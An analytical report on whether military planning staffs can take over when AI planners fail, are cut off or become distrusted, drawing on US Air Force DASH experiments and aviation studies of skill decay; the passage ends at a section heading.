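# Keeping human planners able to take over when AI plans military operations

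## Planning staffs, AI planners and what a fallback requires

A military planning staff is the group of officers who turn a commander's aim into a workable plan and update it during the fighting. Until recently, people did all the thinking this requires. During 2025 and 2026 the United States began to give parts of the work to AI systems, some of which propose plans as well as write them up. A force that comes to rely on these systems has to consider what happens if one stops working, an enemy cuts it off, or commanders no longer trust its output. The officers would then have to plan by themselves, perhaps at short notice and in the middle of a campaign.

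### What a planning staff does

Staffs exist because no commander can take in everything that bears on a decision. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a staff as a way of spreading mental work, in which each section holds part of the information, such as intelligence on the enemy or the state of supplies, and passes its judgements up to the commander. Armies use a set procedure to combine these parts. The US Army's is the military decision-making process, which *Military Decisionmaking Process* (Center for Army Lessons Learned, 2015) lays out for junior officers.

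Planning begins when an order arrives from a higher headquarters. The staff gathers its maps and documents and works out how much time it has. In the next step, mission analysis, it studies what the higher commander wants, which jobs the order states and which it only implies, what forces are available, what the enemy and the ground allow, and which of the staff's beliefs are facts and which are assumptions. In *Planning* (2025), Esli Pitts, a retired colonel who observed many staffs on exercise in Germany, describes how staffs handle an order to cross a river. An inexperienced staff writes "conduct river crossing" on its list of tasks and moves on. A good staff asks where the river is narrow enough and the banks firm enough for a bridge, and the answer shapes the rest of the plan.

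Next the staff drafts courses of action, which are candidate plans for which forces do what, where and when. The staff tests each one in a wargame, playing it through step by step against the enemy's likely responses, then compares the results and recommends one to the commander, who makes the choice. The staff then writes the order, and the units rehearse it. Pitts thinks many plans go wrong in the wargame, because it tends to happen late at night and tired officers answer "no change" at every step. The gaps then appear in battle when, for example, the mortars run out of ammunition because nobody decided what event should trigger the next delivery.

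Planning continues after a division publishes its order. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a US Army study of how divisions plan in large-scale combat, calls any plan "an interim product". In a division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more, one cell controls the current fight, a second prepares the next one, and a plans cell works on whatever lies beyond that. The plans cell produces a schedule by the day, and the second cell refines it into blocks of two or four hours. A properly manned plans cell needs about two days to complete the whole process, and the division has to request outside support 72 to 96 hours before the action it is for. These lead times delay the effects of a halt in planning. A division that stops planning on Monday may fight quite well on Tuesday but lack the support it needs on Friday because nobody requested it.

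Throughout, each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own area and of how any change affects the plan. Richards and Arrington treat the running estimate as the basic unit of staff work, and it is among the tasks they would most readily give to a machine.

### What AI does in this work at the end of 2026

In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, written for West Point's Modern War Institute, Dorothy Reid (2026) distinguishes two generations of tools. Language models search for information, summarise reports and draft orders. AI agents go further by taking an objective, working through a sequence of steps with limited human direction, checking their own progress and adapting. Several agents can divide a staff's work, with one retrieving information, another developing options for the mix of forces and a third combining the results.

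This difference matters a good deal for a fallback. A staff that loses a drafting tool works more slowly, but its officers decided what the draft should contain and still know why. If the tool proposed the plan, no one may ever have thought through some of the reasoning behind it.

GenAI.mil, the general AI platform of the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), belongs mostly with the search and drafting tools. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that it had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 agents. The uses that Stanley (2026) mentions in the *Written Statement for the Record*, looking up federal law and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, are closer to reference work than to planning. By September, according to the Air Force Personnel Center,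 the platform offered ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini.

The Maven Smart System is closer to operations. It grew out of a 2017 project to pick out threats in drone video and now gives more than 50,000 users, from deployed operators to the president, a shared picture of the battlefield and common workflows. Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and says the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. That is a large change, but choosing and ordering targets is still a narrower job than deciding how a whole force should move, fight and supply itself.

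Agent Network, which the department launched in June 2026, comes closest to proposing plans. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and produce options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. That announcement is mostly about targeting and battle management, but MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, lists operational planning among the intended uses. The announcement includes no measure of how good the options are. US Air Force tests in 2025 provide better evidence that software can draft courses of action, which one system did in under a minute. AI planners are therefore entering headquarters, but the public record does not show that any large US headquarters has handed over all of its planning.

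People still approve the plans. The Department of War states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But approving plans exercises a different ability from making them, so an officer who spends all day accepting or rejecting finished options gets little practice at planning. Even the practice at approving may be poor. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that people who supervise AI agents often develop approval fatigue and stop looking closely at what they approve. Much of the paper's evidence on agents comes from programmers, who have neither a commander's reasons to be careful nor a commander's deadlines.

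### Failure, denial and distrust

A staff can lose its AI planner through failure, denial of access or distrust. These causes differ in how much warning the staff gets and whether another AI could replace it.

Failure means that the system breaks down or goes wrong without anyone attacking it. A server can crash without warning, but everybody notices. Bad plans that read well are more dangerous, because the staff has in effect lost its planner without knowing it. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) sees a similar risk in plausible products that hide where somebody needs to exercise judgement. A second AI can often take over if the fault lies in the first model, but not if it lies in the data, because the second AI would, for example, plan the same impossible march from the same wrong fuel figures.

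Denial is loss through enemy action, such as jamming, a cyberattack or the destruction of communications. Stanley testified that Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war, but did not report that any staff lost its planning tools as a result. The enemy chooses when to attack, and has every reason to choose a moment when the plan must change quickly. A spare model does not help if the staff can reach it only through the same severed link. The department's answer is computing power that travels with the force, including planned "data centers in a box" of up to one megawatt that, according to Stanley, would work when disconnected. These would keep a model running, but once cut off it would stop receiving reports from elsewhere and would have to plan on increasingly old information.

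In the case of distrust, the system still runs, but commanders or their government stop relying on it. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reports that in March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, voiced concern that military users might come to depend on a single tool that a rogue developer had poisoned. Planners can get the most warning when distrust takes the form of a policy decision. They were still using Anthropic's Claude that month while the Pentagon worked to replace it. Distrust can also come overnight, after one disastrous plan. Another company's model is the obvious substitute, and CDO Magazine reports that the Pentagon intends to keep a broad range of AI suppliers for this kind of reason. A substitute helps less if commanders distrust something that all the models share. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence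 Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call such sameness "algorithmic monoculture" and fear that systems built alike will miss the same deceptions.

When an AI planner is lost, then, the first fallback is often a different AI. Human planners matter most when the enemy has cut the communications links, when the underlying data is bad, or when the doubt extends to AI planning in general. Those conditions also make it difficult to start planning by hand.

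### What a staff needs in order to take over

Fallback capacity is a staff's ability to produce and run an adequate plan, in the time available, without the AI. The plan may take longer to produce and be worse than the AI's, as long as it is good enough to fight with. Meeting even this standard takes skill, current knowledge of the situation, enough people, and usable data and tools.

Planning skill was in short supply before AI arrived. In 2015 the Center for Army Lessons Learned reported "a significant loss of unit ability" to carry out detailed planning, based on about a decade of observations from deployments and training centres. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, calls many battalion planners young and inexperienced. The staffs that Pitts watched had always just formed and were going through the planning process for the first or second time.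 Formal schooling did not guarantee a good plan either. One battalion, whose planners had been to staff college, had enough time and wrote its order to seize an airfield weeks before the exercise, but its plan for what came after the parachute drop was little more than a route on the map and a circle round the objective. Given fifteen minutes during the review afterwards, the same officers drew up a much better one. These are trainers' impressions, not measurements, and they come mostly from smaller units than the commands that Agent Network serves. Still, they mean that weak planning in 2027 would not by itself prove that AI had caused it.

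Knowledge of the situation is separate from planning skill and goes out of date far faster. An expert planner who has been away for a week is not much use until somebody explains what has happened. In an ordinary staff, officers pick up this knowledge while keeping the running estimates. If software keeps the estimates, officers can read them instead, but reading takes less effort and they will probably remember less.

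A division headquarters has few planners. It may have more than 580 people, but Harrell gives only nine authorised posts for the plans cell and five for the cell that prepares the next fight, and finds that divisions struggle to fill even these posts. The smaller cell is supposed to borrow specialists from other sections, but in exercises this does not work. AI makes further cuts tempting, and some reformers propose smaller staffs. But Richards and Arrington, who argue for smaller headquarters, concede that spare people help a headquarters survive a severed network or the loss of a section chief.

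The need for data and tools is easy to overlook. Planners need to know where units are and how much fuel they have, in a form they can use when the AI is unavailable. Harrell observes that one planning cell often hands its work to the next by dropping files in a folder, and recommends a physical map board with overlays and a face-to-face briefing. This advice is about clear handovers rather than AI, but a map board also works when the network is jammed.

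Having plenty of one of these things does not make up for lacking another. Suppose an AI planner has kept a division's running estimates and drafted its plans for three weeks when jamming cuts the link at noon, with a river crossing due at dawn. The division has fourteen trained planners who practised working by hand that spring. They have paper maps, a printed copy of the current order, a local archive of reports and working radios. Under the order, the only bridging company stays in a village to the south, where it seems to be doing nothing. When an enemy attack destroys a bridge in the north that evening, the planners send the company there. But the AI had kept it in the south because four days of scattered reports showed the water rising at the ford where the division meant to cross. Those reports are among thousands in the archive, and no officer had read them in order because none had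 needed to. At dawn the ford is too deep, and the leading brigade is stuck on the bank under fire. The staff had the skill, people and tools it needed but lacked current knowledge, and with another day it would probably have found the answer.

### Losing the skill, or never gaining it

Of the four requirements, skill is the one that a long period of successful AI planning would most directly reduce, through skill decay and failure to learn. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, while failure to learn means never acquiring it because a machine did the work from the start. A refresher course might be enough for a major who planned by hand for ten years and then stopped. A lieutenant whose first headquarters already had an AI planner needs teaching from the beginning, by someone who can still plan by hand. An army could therefore appear to have enough skilled planners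 for years because of its older officers, and discover the shortage only as they leave.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the problem in 1983, calling it an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose both their skill and their grasp of what is going on, so they are least ready to step in when it matters most. The argument holds even if the operators are diligent and the machine is good, because a good machine handles the ordinary cases on which people used to practise. They are left with the rare cases it cannot handle, which are likely to be harder than average. In a headquarters, this means that officers who have not written a plan for a year would have to write their next one with the network down and the enemy attacking.

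Mitchell and colleagues think the irony applies to AI agents. They cite studies of declining skill and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI for long periods, and add that beginners may never build the basic skills they would need to take over. Theirs is a position paper, with no experiment of its own and no evidence from military planners. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat reach a similar conclusion from military theory. They start from Clausewitz's *coup d'œil*, the commander's ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation, and argue that it develops through repeated independent judgement, which reliance on AI takes away. They want forces to keep an analogue fallback.

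Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology raised this worry for a wider audience in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (August 2026). The essay examines what could happen to military decision-making and human judgement as the Pentagon brings more capable AI into operations and training. The title's image fits planning staffs rather well, because a hollowed-out headquarters would still have its ranks, hold meetings and issue orders, but fewer of its people could have written those orders themselves.

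The opposing view is that AI relieves officers of drudgery and leaves them more time for judgement. Richards and Arrington would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and keep most of the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it, with more expertise in each officer. This view has considerable merit, since staffs reporting "no change" at two in the morning exercise little judgement, and a planner who no longer has to reformat reports might wargame properly. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also describes AI as freeing users' time for other work, but qualifies this with "in a perfect world".

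The disagreement is over whether the routine work can be separated from the judgement. Pitts's river crossing suggests that often it cannot, because a staff finds out which plans are possible by doing seemingly clerical work such as measuring banks and comparing widths. Other routine work, such as reformatting a spreadsheet, probably teaches planners nothing. Reid asks commanders to draw a "competence line" between tasks for machines, tasks for people and machines together, and abilities that soldiers must keep unaided. To draw it well, commanders would need to know which tasks build judgement and how quickly it fades without them. The Pentagon does not seem to be finding out. In March 2026, Washington Technology found little evidence that it was taking steps to keep its AI users sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them.

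## The US Air Force's tests of AI against human planners in 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas that compared its people with AI at one part of planning. The series was called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams had up to two weeks to write tools for a narrow military task, and the Air Force compared the results with those of people working unaided. In the third experiment, DASH-3, 48% of the human plans were workable, against 97% of those from the best AI tool. For a force that may one day have to plan without its AI, this gap is less discouraging than it looks, because the people in DASH-3 were working outside their usual training and a fallback needs only one workable plan.

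### Who took part and what they had to do

Most of the human participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. Their nearest counterparts in an army division work in the cell that controls the current battle, not in the plans cell. Canadians joined the Americans for DASH-1, and Canada and Britain sent operators to DASH-3. Four companies wrote software for DASH-1, and six did for each of the later rounds. A team of military programmers also built its own tools each time.

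The tasks come from the Air Force's Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, which breaks command into 52 decisions. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, these fall into four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. All three rounds in 2025 dealt with battle management, which has 13 of the decisions, and none covered the area the Air Force calls battle planning.

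In DASH-1, in April, operators decided which actions, such as attacking or resupplying, were possible, permissible and desirable for a given object. In DASH-2, in July, they chose the best available weapon for a target. In DASH-3, in September, they planned courses of action. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) defines this task as starting with a target and a weapon already matched to it. The planner works out what support is needed, then builds a web of events that takes every participant through the action and to where it ends up afterwards. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, gives the example of a bomber that could approach from several directions. Each route has its own risks and its own need for refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defences.

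Some of the DASH-3 problems were standard work for the operators, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base. As examples of less standard problems, Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* mentions a strange electromagnetic signal that the operators had to investigate and a disabled Navy ship that they had to protect as it drifted. All of these are much smaller problems than planning a division's operations for the coming week.

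### What counted as a viable plan

The Air Force rated courses of action as "viable and tactically valid" or not, but its public accounts of DASH-3 do not give the scoring rules. There are some clues. The research laboratory's request told companies that it would assess speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Henley reports in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that, after a trial of the same task in September 2024, Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the team, spoke of options that are "physically possible and tactically sound". Richards and Arrington take viability to mean that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. On this reading, a viable plan need not be a good one, and a plan could pass even if it is exactly what the enemy expects.

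The Air Force has also not named the judges for DASH-3 or said whether they knew which plans came from software. In the 2024 trial, members of Cannon's team assessed the tools themselves. The team exists to modernise command and has an interest in the software doing well, which could influence a judge's view of a borderline plan. Such bias would probably not produce a gap as wide as 48% to 97%, but it might account for some of it.

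### DASH-2 and the plans that would not work

In DASH-1, which set the pattern for later comparisons, operators ran a scenario with their normal tools and then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell to about a seventh and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Some of the speed gain may have come from practice, since the run without AI came first.

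The reported speed-ups for DASH-2 are much larger. Major General Robert Claude told reporters in September 2025 that people using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. In *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Breaking Defense calculated that this was a 400-fold difference per plan. Ohlund put the speed-up at only sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, so the two officers were presumably measuring different things.

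The general and the official article also describe the quality of the AI's plans differently. The general said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the mistakes were subtle, such as a failure to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. The article, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true, because the human crews also made mistakes. The Air Force did not publish a human error rate for DASH-2, so "on par" could mean that the software and the crews both did well or that both did poorly.

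Only one company's tool has a firm accuracy figure. About 70% of its recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If their error rate was similar, about 90 of every 300 solutions were invalid, far more than a crew could find by reading through them. The software ranked its suggestions, so nobody had to read all 300, but a plan with a subtle mistake can easily rank near the top.

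The general concluded that, for the foreseeable future, people would have to check the plans. An officer has to know how clouds affect sensors to notice that a plan relies on the wrong sensor for cloudy weather. A staff whose planning skill has faded is therefore less likely to catch such a mistake.

### DASH-3 and the gap of 48% to 97%

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable. AI systems could do the work in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's options were viable. The organisers also looked for hallucinations, or facts the software had made up, and saw none.

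The comparison is uneven because it sets the best of several AI tools against what seems to be a human average. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the best human crew's score. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the company behind the winning tool had also prepared its input by putting all the data into a common form, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written guidance. The human operators received the same material, about 20 pages of orders and weapons statistics, but had to remember it under pressure, and many forgot parts or got them wrong. In a real headquarters, someone would have to prepare the data repeatedly as reports came in, possibly from units that were under fire and reporting badly.

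The organisers also wanted to make the operators uncomfortable, so they gave them an hour for problems that mixed air, space, sea and cyber operations, although most of the operators had trained only for the air. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Others were more senior, and SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* quotes Ohlund calling the group "a great mix". All of them had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. The 48% therefore does not measure how often Air Force personnel produce workable plans in their ordinary jobs.

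The 48% figure from DASH-3 may still be a fair guide to how a staff would perform just after losing its AI planner. That staff would also be short of time, flooded with information it had not absorbed and working with unfamiliar tools. It might do better than 48% because it would know its own forces, but the conditions in DASH-3 are not so different from its own that the figure can be dismissed.

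First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the AI's output as "about 80% solutions", a good but imperfect foundation. This is consistent with the 97%, because a feasible plan can still need an experienced person to improve it. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects, such as a closed airfield, themselves. The general's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 was a mismatch between sensor and weather, so DASH-3 was probably a weak test of whether the software had stopped making that kind of mistake.

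Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use and that generating courses of action is one of the 13 steps needed for an executable plan. But programmers had built the tools in a two-week sprint. The AI should improve with longer development and better models, while nothing in the experiments would make the human crews better. Richards and Arrington acknowledge the prepared data and the short sprint, but still use this result as part of their argument for smaller headquarters.

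### The chance that one of three plans works

A staff that has lost its AI needs one plan that works, and it can draft several. Suppose each human plan has a 48% chance of being viable, and the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail. The chance that three plans all fail is then 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52, or about 14%, so the chance that at least one is viable is about 86%. With five plans it would be about 96%, nearly the best AI's rate for a single plan. Drafting three plans would not take very long. If the 19 minutes in DASH-3 was the time for one plan, three would take just under an hour, and the crews in DASH-2 made three simpler ones in 16 minutes.

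But the three plans are probably not independent, because the same people write them all from the same briefing. If they have misremembered the range of a missile, or if nobody in the room understands jamming, every plan that depends on it will fail. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the operators understood half of the problems and produced viable plans for those 96% of the time, but never produced one for the other half. Their overall rate would still be 48%, but the chance of at least one viable plan in three would be only about 50%, because they would nearly always succeed on the familiar problems at the first attempt and would keep failing on the rest. Since the DASH-3 problems ranged from an ordinary airstrike to a drifting ship, the truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. The Air Force could settle the question by publishing the results for each problem.

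The staff also has to recognise which plan works, because the 86% is only the chance that at least one of the three is viable. A staff that picked one at random would have a 48% chance of choosing a viable plan. Wargaming is supposed to help the staff choose by exposing flaws, such as running out of fuel, before anyone flies the plan. For a fallback, the ability to test plans therefore matters about as much as the ability to write them. Having officers draft their plans separately would also help, so that one person's mistake does not spread to all three.

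Even so, the calculation is mildly encouraging. People who were hurried, partly inexperienced and working outside their field produced a workable plan nearly half the time, and a staff with several attempts and a decent wargame should do better. This is separate from the question of whether a commander who still has a working AI should ever choose a human plan over a better one from the AI.

### What the tests leave out

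A simulated mission in DASH-2 lasted 45 minutes, and the operators in DASH-3 had an hour. Everyone started from the same briefing, so nobody could fall behind on events as a staff might after leaving its running estimates to software for three weeks. Nobody had to keep a plan going for days either, or correct it as supplies ran short and units arrived late.

More importantly for fallback, no operator in the published accounts took over from an AI partway through. In DASH-1 and DASH-2, the teams recorded the human baseline before the operators had used the new tools. These crews had never come to depend on an AI planner, so their results show what people can do before any skill decay.

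The 2026 rounds have not filled the gap. In May, a larger experiment called MASH linked the three tasks from 2025 into a single workflow. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and completed five or six with the software's help. That is one crew's experience, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). Another DASH round followed in July, with a crew under a Space Force officer. The official article, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no viability rates. Ohlund says future rounds will pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would be closer to a planning staff's work and much harder to score.

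There is little other evidence from 2026. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for Marines and other service members to fight simulated battles against an AI-controlled enemy. This would test whether people can beat an AI, which is a higher standard than viability, but not whether they can take over from one. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the software company Scale AI advertises a 36% cut in planning time from Thunderforge, a project at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. This is marketing, yet even the vendor's figure for planning at a major headquarters is much smaller than the speed-ups in DASH. Better results may exist in secret, and Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, say that security restrictions make it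 hard to judge how mature any country's systems are.

To test whether planners can take over from the AI, the Air Force would have to reverse the order of its experiments, by letting a crew work with the AI long enough to start leaving the details to it and then switching it off with a plan half finished. DASH already has the crews, the scenarios and a way of scoring plans, so an extra run would cost little. Two weeks is too short for planners to lose much skill, but long enough to find out whether they know what is in the AI's plan.

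## Flight planners and airline pilots tested without automation

Aviation researchers have run a small version of the test that the Air Force has not run. At Iowa State University, Katherine Volz, Michael Dorneich and colleagues let students plan flights with an automated tool for several weeks and then took the tool away. Other researchers tested airline pilots in simulators, some after years of flying with cockpit computers and some after up to two years away from flying. The tools were conventional automation, not AI. The results suggest that thinking skills can fade within weeks or months, often sooner than aircraft-handling skills. However, the evidence that automation causes the loss is weaker than the researchers imply in their summaries.

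### The Iowa State experiment

Volz, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation*, randomly assigned participants to three groups. Everyone did flight-planning calculations five times, once every two weeks, and worked by hand in the first and last trials. In the three trials between, the manual group continued by hand, the alternating group used an automated tool only in the second and fourth trials, and the automated group used the tool every time. By the last trial, performance had fallen the most in the automated group and the least in the manual group.

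The master's thesis *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) gives the numbers. Part of its chapter on the experiment had already appeared in the 2016 paper. *Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning* (Volz and Dorneich, 2020) describes the same design and again ranks the automated group worst and the manual group best. The three publications therefore probably report a single experiment, and their agreement should not count as replication.

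According to the thesis, 59 undergraduates began the experiment and 46 finished it, about fifteen per group. None had planned a flight before. The manual tool was the E6-B, a circular slide rule for pilots, and the automated tool was a tablet version of it. In a typical question, students had to find the heading and ground speed for a course of 300 degrees and an airspeed of 165 knots, with a wind from 240 degrees at 38 knots. (The answers are about 288 degrees and 143 knots.) Other questions covered distance, flying time and fuel. The students had to complete a practice test without errors before the first trial. Each trial had six questions, and nobody told the students afterwards whether their answers were right.

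Volz chose these tasks after interviewing pilots about how they plan. The pilots thought that calculation and estimation were especially hard for novices, and they used rough estimates to check the computer's exact answers. A pilot who can no longer estimate might therefore miss a wrong fuel figure. But the experiment tested only the arithmetic that goes into a flight plan, leaving out choosing a route, judging the weather and checking for closed runways. Military staffs do similar arithmetic when they work out how long a column will take to reach a river and how much fuel it will burn.

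### How well each group worked by hand

The table compares the groups in the first and last trials, when everyone worked by hand. Workload is the students' own rating of how demanding the task was.

| Group | Correct, first trial | Correct, last trial | Minutes, last trial | Workload, last trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 73% | 50% | 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Automated | 78% | 37% | 10.1 | 5.7 |

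Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in all three groups. Even the manual group, which practised every two weeks, dropped to 53% by the second trial and then stayed near that level. Volz suggests a lack of feedback may be the cause, since the students could not tell whether they were using the right method. If so, a headquarters that practises planning by hand also needs someone to point out planners' mistakes.

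The automated group's accuracy fell more than the manual group's, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). Part of it arose because the automated group had started five points higher. In the last trial, the manual group's 50% and the automated group's 37% did not differ significantly, and the gap was less than one question out of six. Based on the standard errors in the thesis, the true gap could plausibly range from about 33 points in the manual group's favour to 7 points in the automated group's. Volz calls the hypothesis that automation causes a larger loss of skill "fully supported", which seems too strong for these figures.

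The evidence on time and effort is stronger. In the last trial, the automated group, students who had relied on the tool, took about three minutes longer than the manual group and rated the work as more demanding than either of the other groups did. Both differences were reliable, and the group's answers were no better for the extra time and effort. For a staff under time pressure, this may matter as much as accuracy.

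It is less clear whether alternating preserved the skill. The alternating group's final accuracy was close to the manual group's, but neither its final accuracy nor its decline from the first trial was reliably better than the automated group's. Its one reliable advantage over the automated group was a lower workload. Still, the alternating students used the slide rule only every four weeks and finished within three points of those who used it every two weeks. If a larger experiment found the same, planners could keep about as much skill with half as much manual practice. Each group had only about fifteen people, so the result is a stronger reason to run that experiment than to adopt a particular training schedule.

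The design also lacked a group that did no flight planning between the first and last trials, so there is no way to tell whether using the tool damaged the students' skill or merely failed to exercise it. The difference matters to an army because it affects the remedy. Separate practice should be enough if the only problem is that an AI planner gives officers no practice, but if using it also teaches them to stop checking, they would have to change how they work with it every day.

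These students had only just learned the skill, like a lieutenant who took one course on manual planning before joining a headquarters with an AI planner. Their results are weak evidence about a major with ten years' experience.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Airline pilots are more like the major. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested sixteen of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that the pilots had averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. This computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and changes the navigation settings at each point along the way.

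The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. When they flew the arrival by hand from the basic instruments, they went off course in one of 48 assignments. None strayed from an assigned altitude during the approach. They did worse at a busier moment, when they had to break off a landing and climb away. There, in one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

Casner's team then asked the pilots to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons on the ground. All had learned this method, but none had practised it recently. Nearly all could still tune the receiver and fly to the beacon, but many failed to keep track of where they were and what they had to do next. Seven of the sixteen misjudged where they would have to break off the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and only one completed the exercise without an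 error.

The researchers also introduced instrument faults without warning. Every pilot noticed a problem with a lagging altimeter, but about a third did not check it against the other instruments, and three quarters drifted from their assigned altitude. Only nine of the sixteen pilots worked out what was wrong with a faulty heading indicator. When all the airspeed readings were false, fifteen came close to stalling. Planning officers might likewise sense a problem with a flawed AI plan but be unable to find the bad assumption.

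Pilots who said their airline's training sometimes included practice with puzzling instruments did no better than the others. The researchers suspected that such training repeats a few familiar failures. A planning staff that always rehearses the same scenario could have the same problem.

The study has a serious weakness as evidence about automation. It had no comparison group of pilots who had kept navigating by hand, and nobody had tested these sixteen when their training was fresh, so some of them might always have made such mistakes. Recent practice could also explain part of the difference between their hand-eye and thinking skills, because they had recently done some hand flying but no beacon navigation.

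Every two minutes or so, Casner's team asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Mentally following what the computer is doing may keep pilots in practice, or better pilots may simply concentrate more. The study, with sixteen pilots, was too small to tell. If the first explanation is right, officers who work through an AI's reasoning would keep more of their skill than officers who only approve its plans.

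Other evidence suggests that hand-flying skills can also decline. In *Flying the Needles*, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. The long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and rely heavily on automation, flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots. Handling and thinking skills therefore probably differ only in how much they decline.

### Pilots returning after months away

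Planning involves several kinds of thinking, which may fade at different rates. Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) studied this for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*. They compared three groups of eight airline-qualified pilots: those flying regularly, those who had been away for six to twelve months, and those who had been away for one to two years. Each pilot went through seven scenarios on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, in either an Airbus A320 or a Boeing 737. The researchers coded what the pilots said and did and examined data from the simulator.

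The pilots' ability to collect information, combine it and estimate appeared more fragile than their ability to predict, plan and communicate. Pilots who had been away often knew what they needed, such as the aircraft's weight or the distance to Los Angeles, but could not remember where in the flight computer to find it. They had also forgotten some of the ways the automatic systems interact. Their knowledge of the basic principles of flight and their local knowledge of the two airports held up well.

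When air traffic control asked the pilots to climb faster, they had trouble estimating whether the aircraft could do it and what rate of climb it would need. Eleven of the pilots who had been away came back for a second session five months later. Some now refused the request because they did not want to do the arithmetic, and three of the five who accepted worked out the wrong rate.

Planning can also suffer when people are out of practice. While preparing for take-off, the pilots who had been away did less planning for terrain, bad weather and a possible abandoned take-off. They were also planning a familiar kind of flight, with charts and procedures that settled much of it in advance. A staff officer who has to invent a new scheme of attack has less guidance to rely on.

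The evidence is mostly qualitative, and with eight pilots in a group, one or two weak performers can make the whole group look worse. Time away from flying also did not explain every failure. Half of the 24 pilots made mistakes when programming a holding pattern, the loop an aircraft flies while it waits, and those who flew regularly did no better than the rest. Some pilots may never have learned the task well. The study also examined absence from flying, whereas officers with an AI planner would still read reports and discuss plans every day. They might keep up their background knowledge better than the absent pilots did, but they would get no more practice at estimating.

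Several pilots were more confident than their performance justified. One who had been away for more than a year admitted to having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance". Pilots' ratings of their own workload did not differ reliably between the groups, but those away the longest made 64% less small talk than the regular flyers, which the researchers took as a possible sign of strain. Planners may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell a commander that they could manage without the AI.

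### Why thinking skills might fade faster

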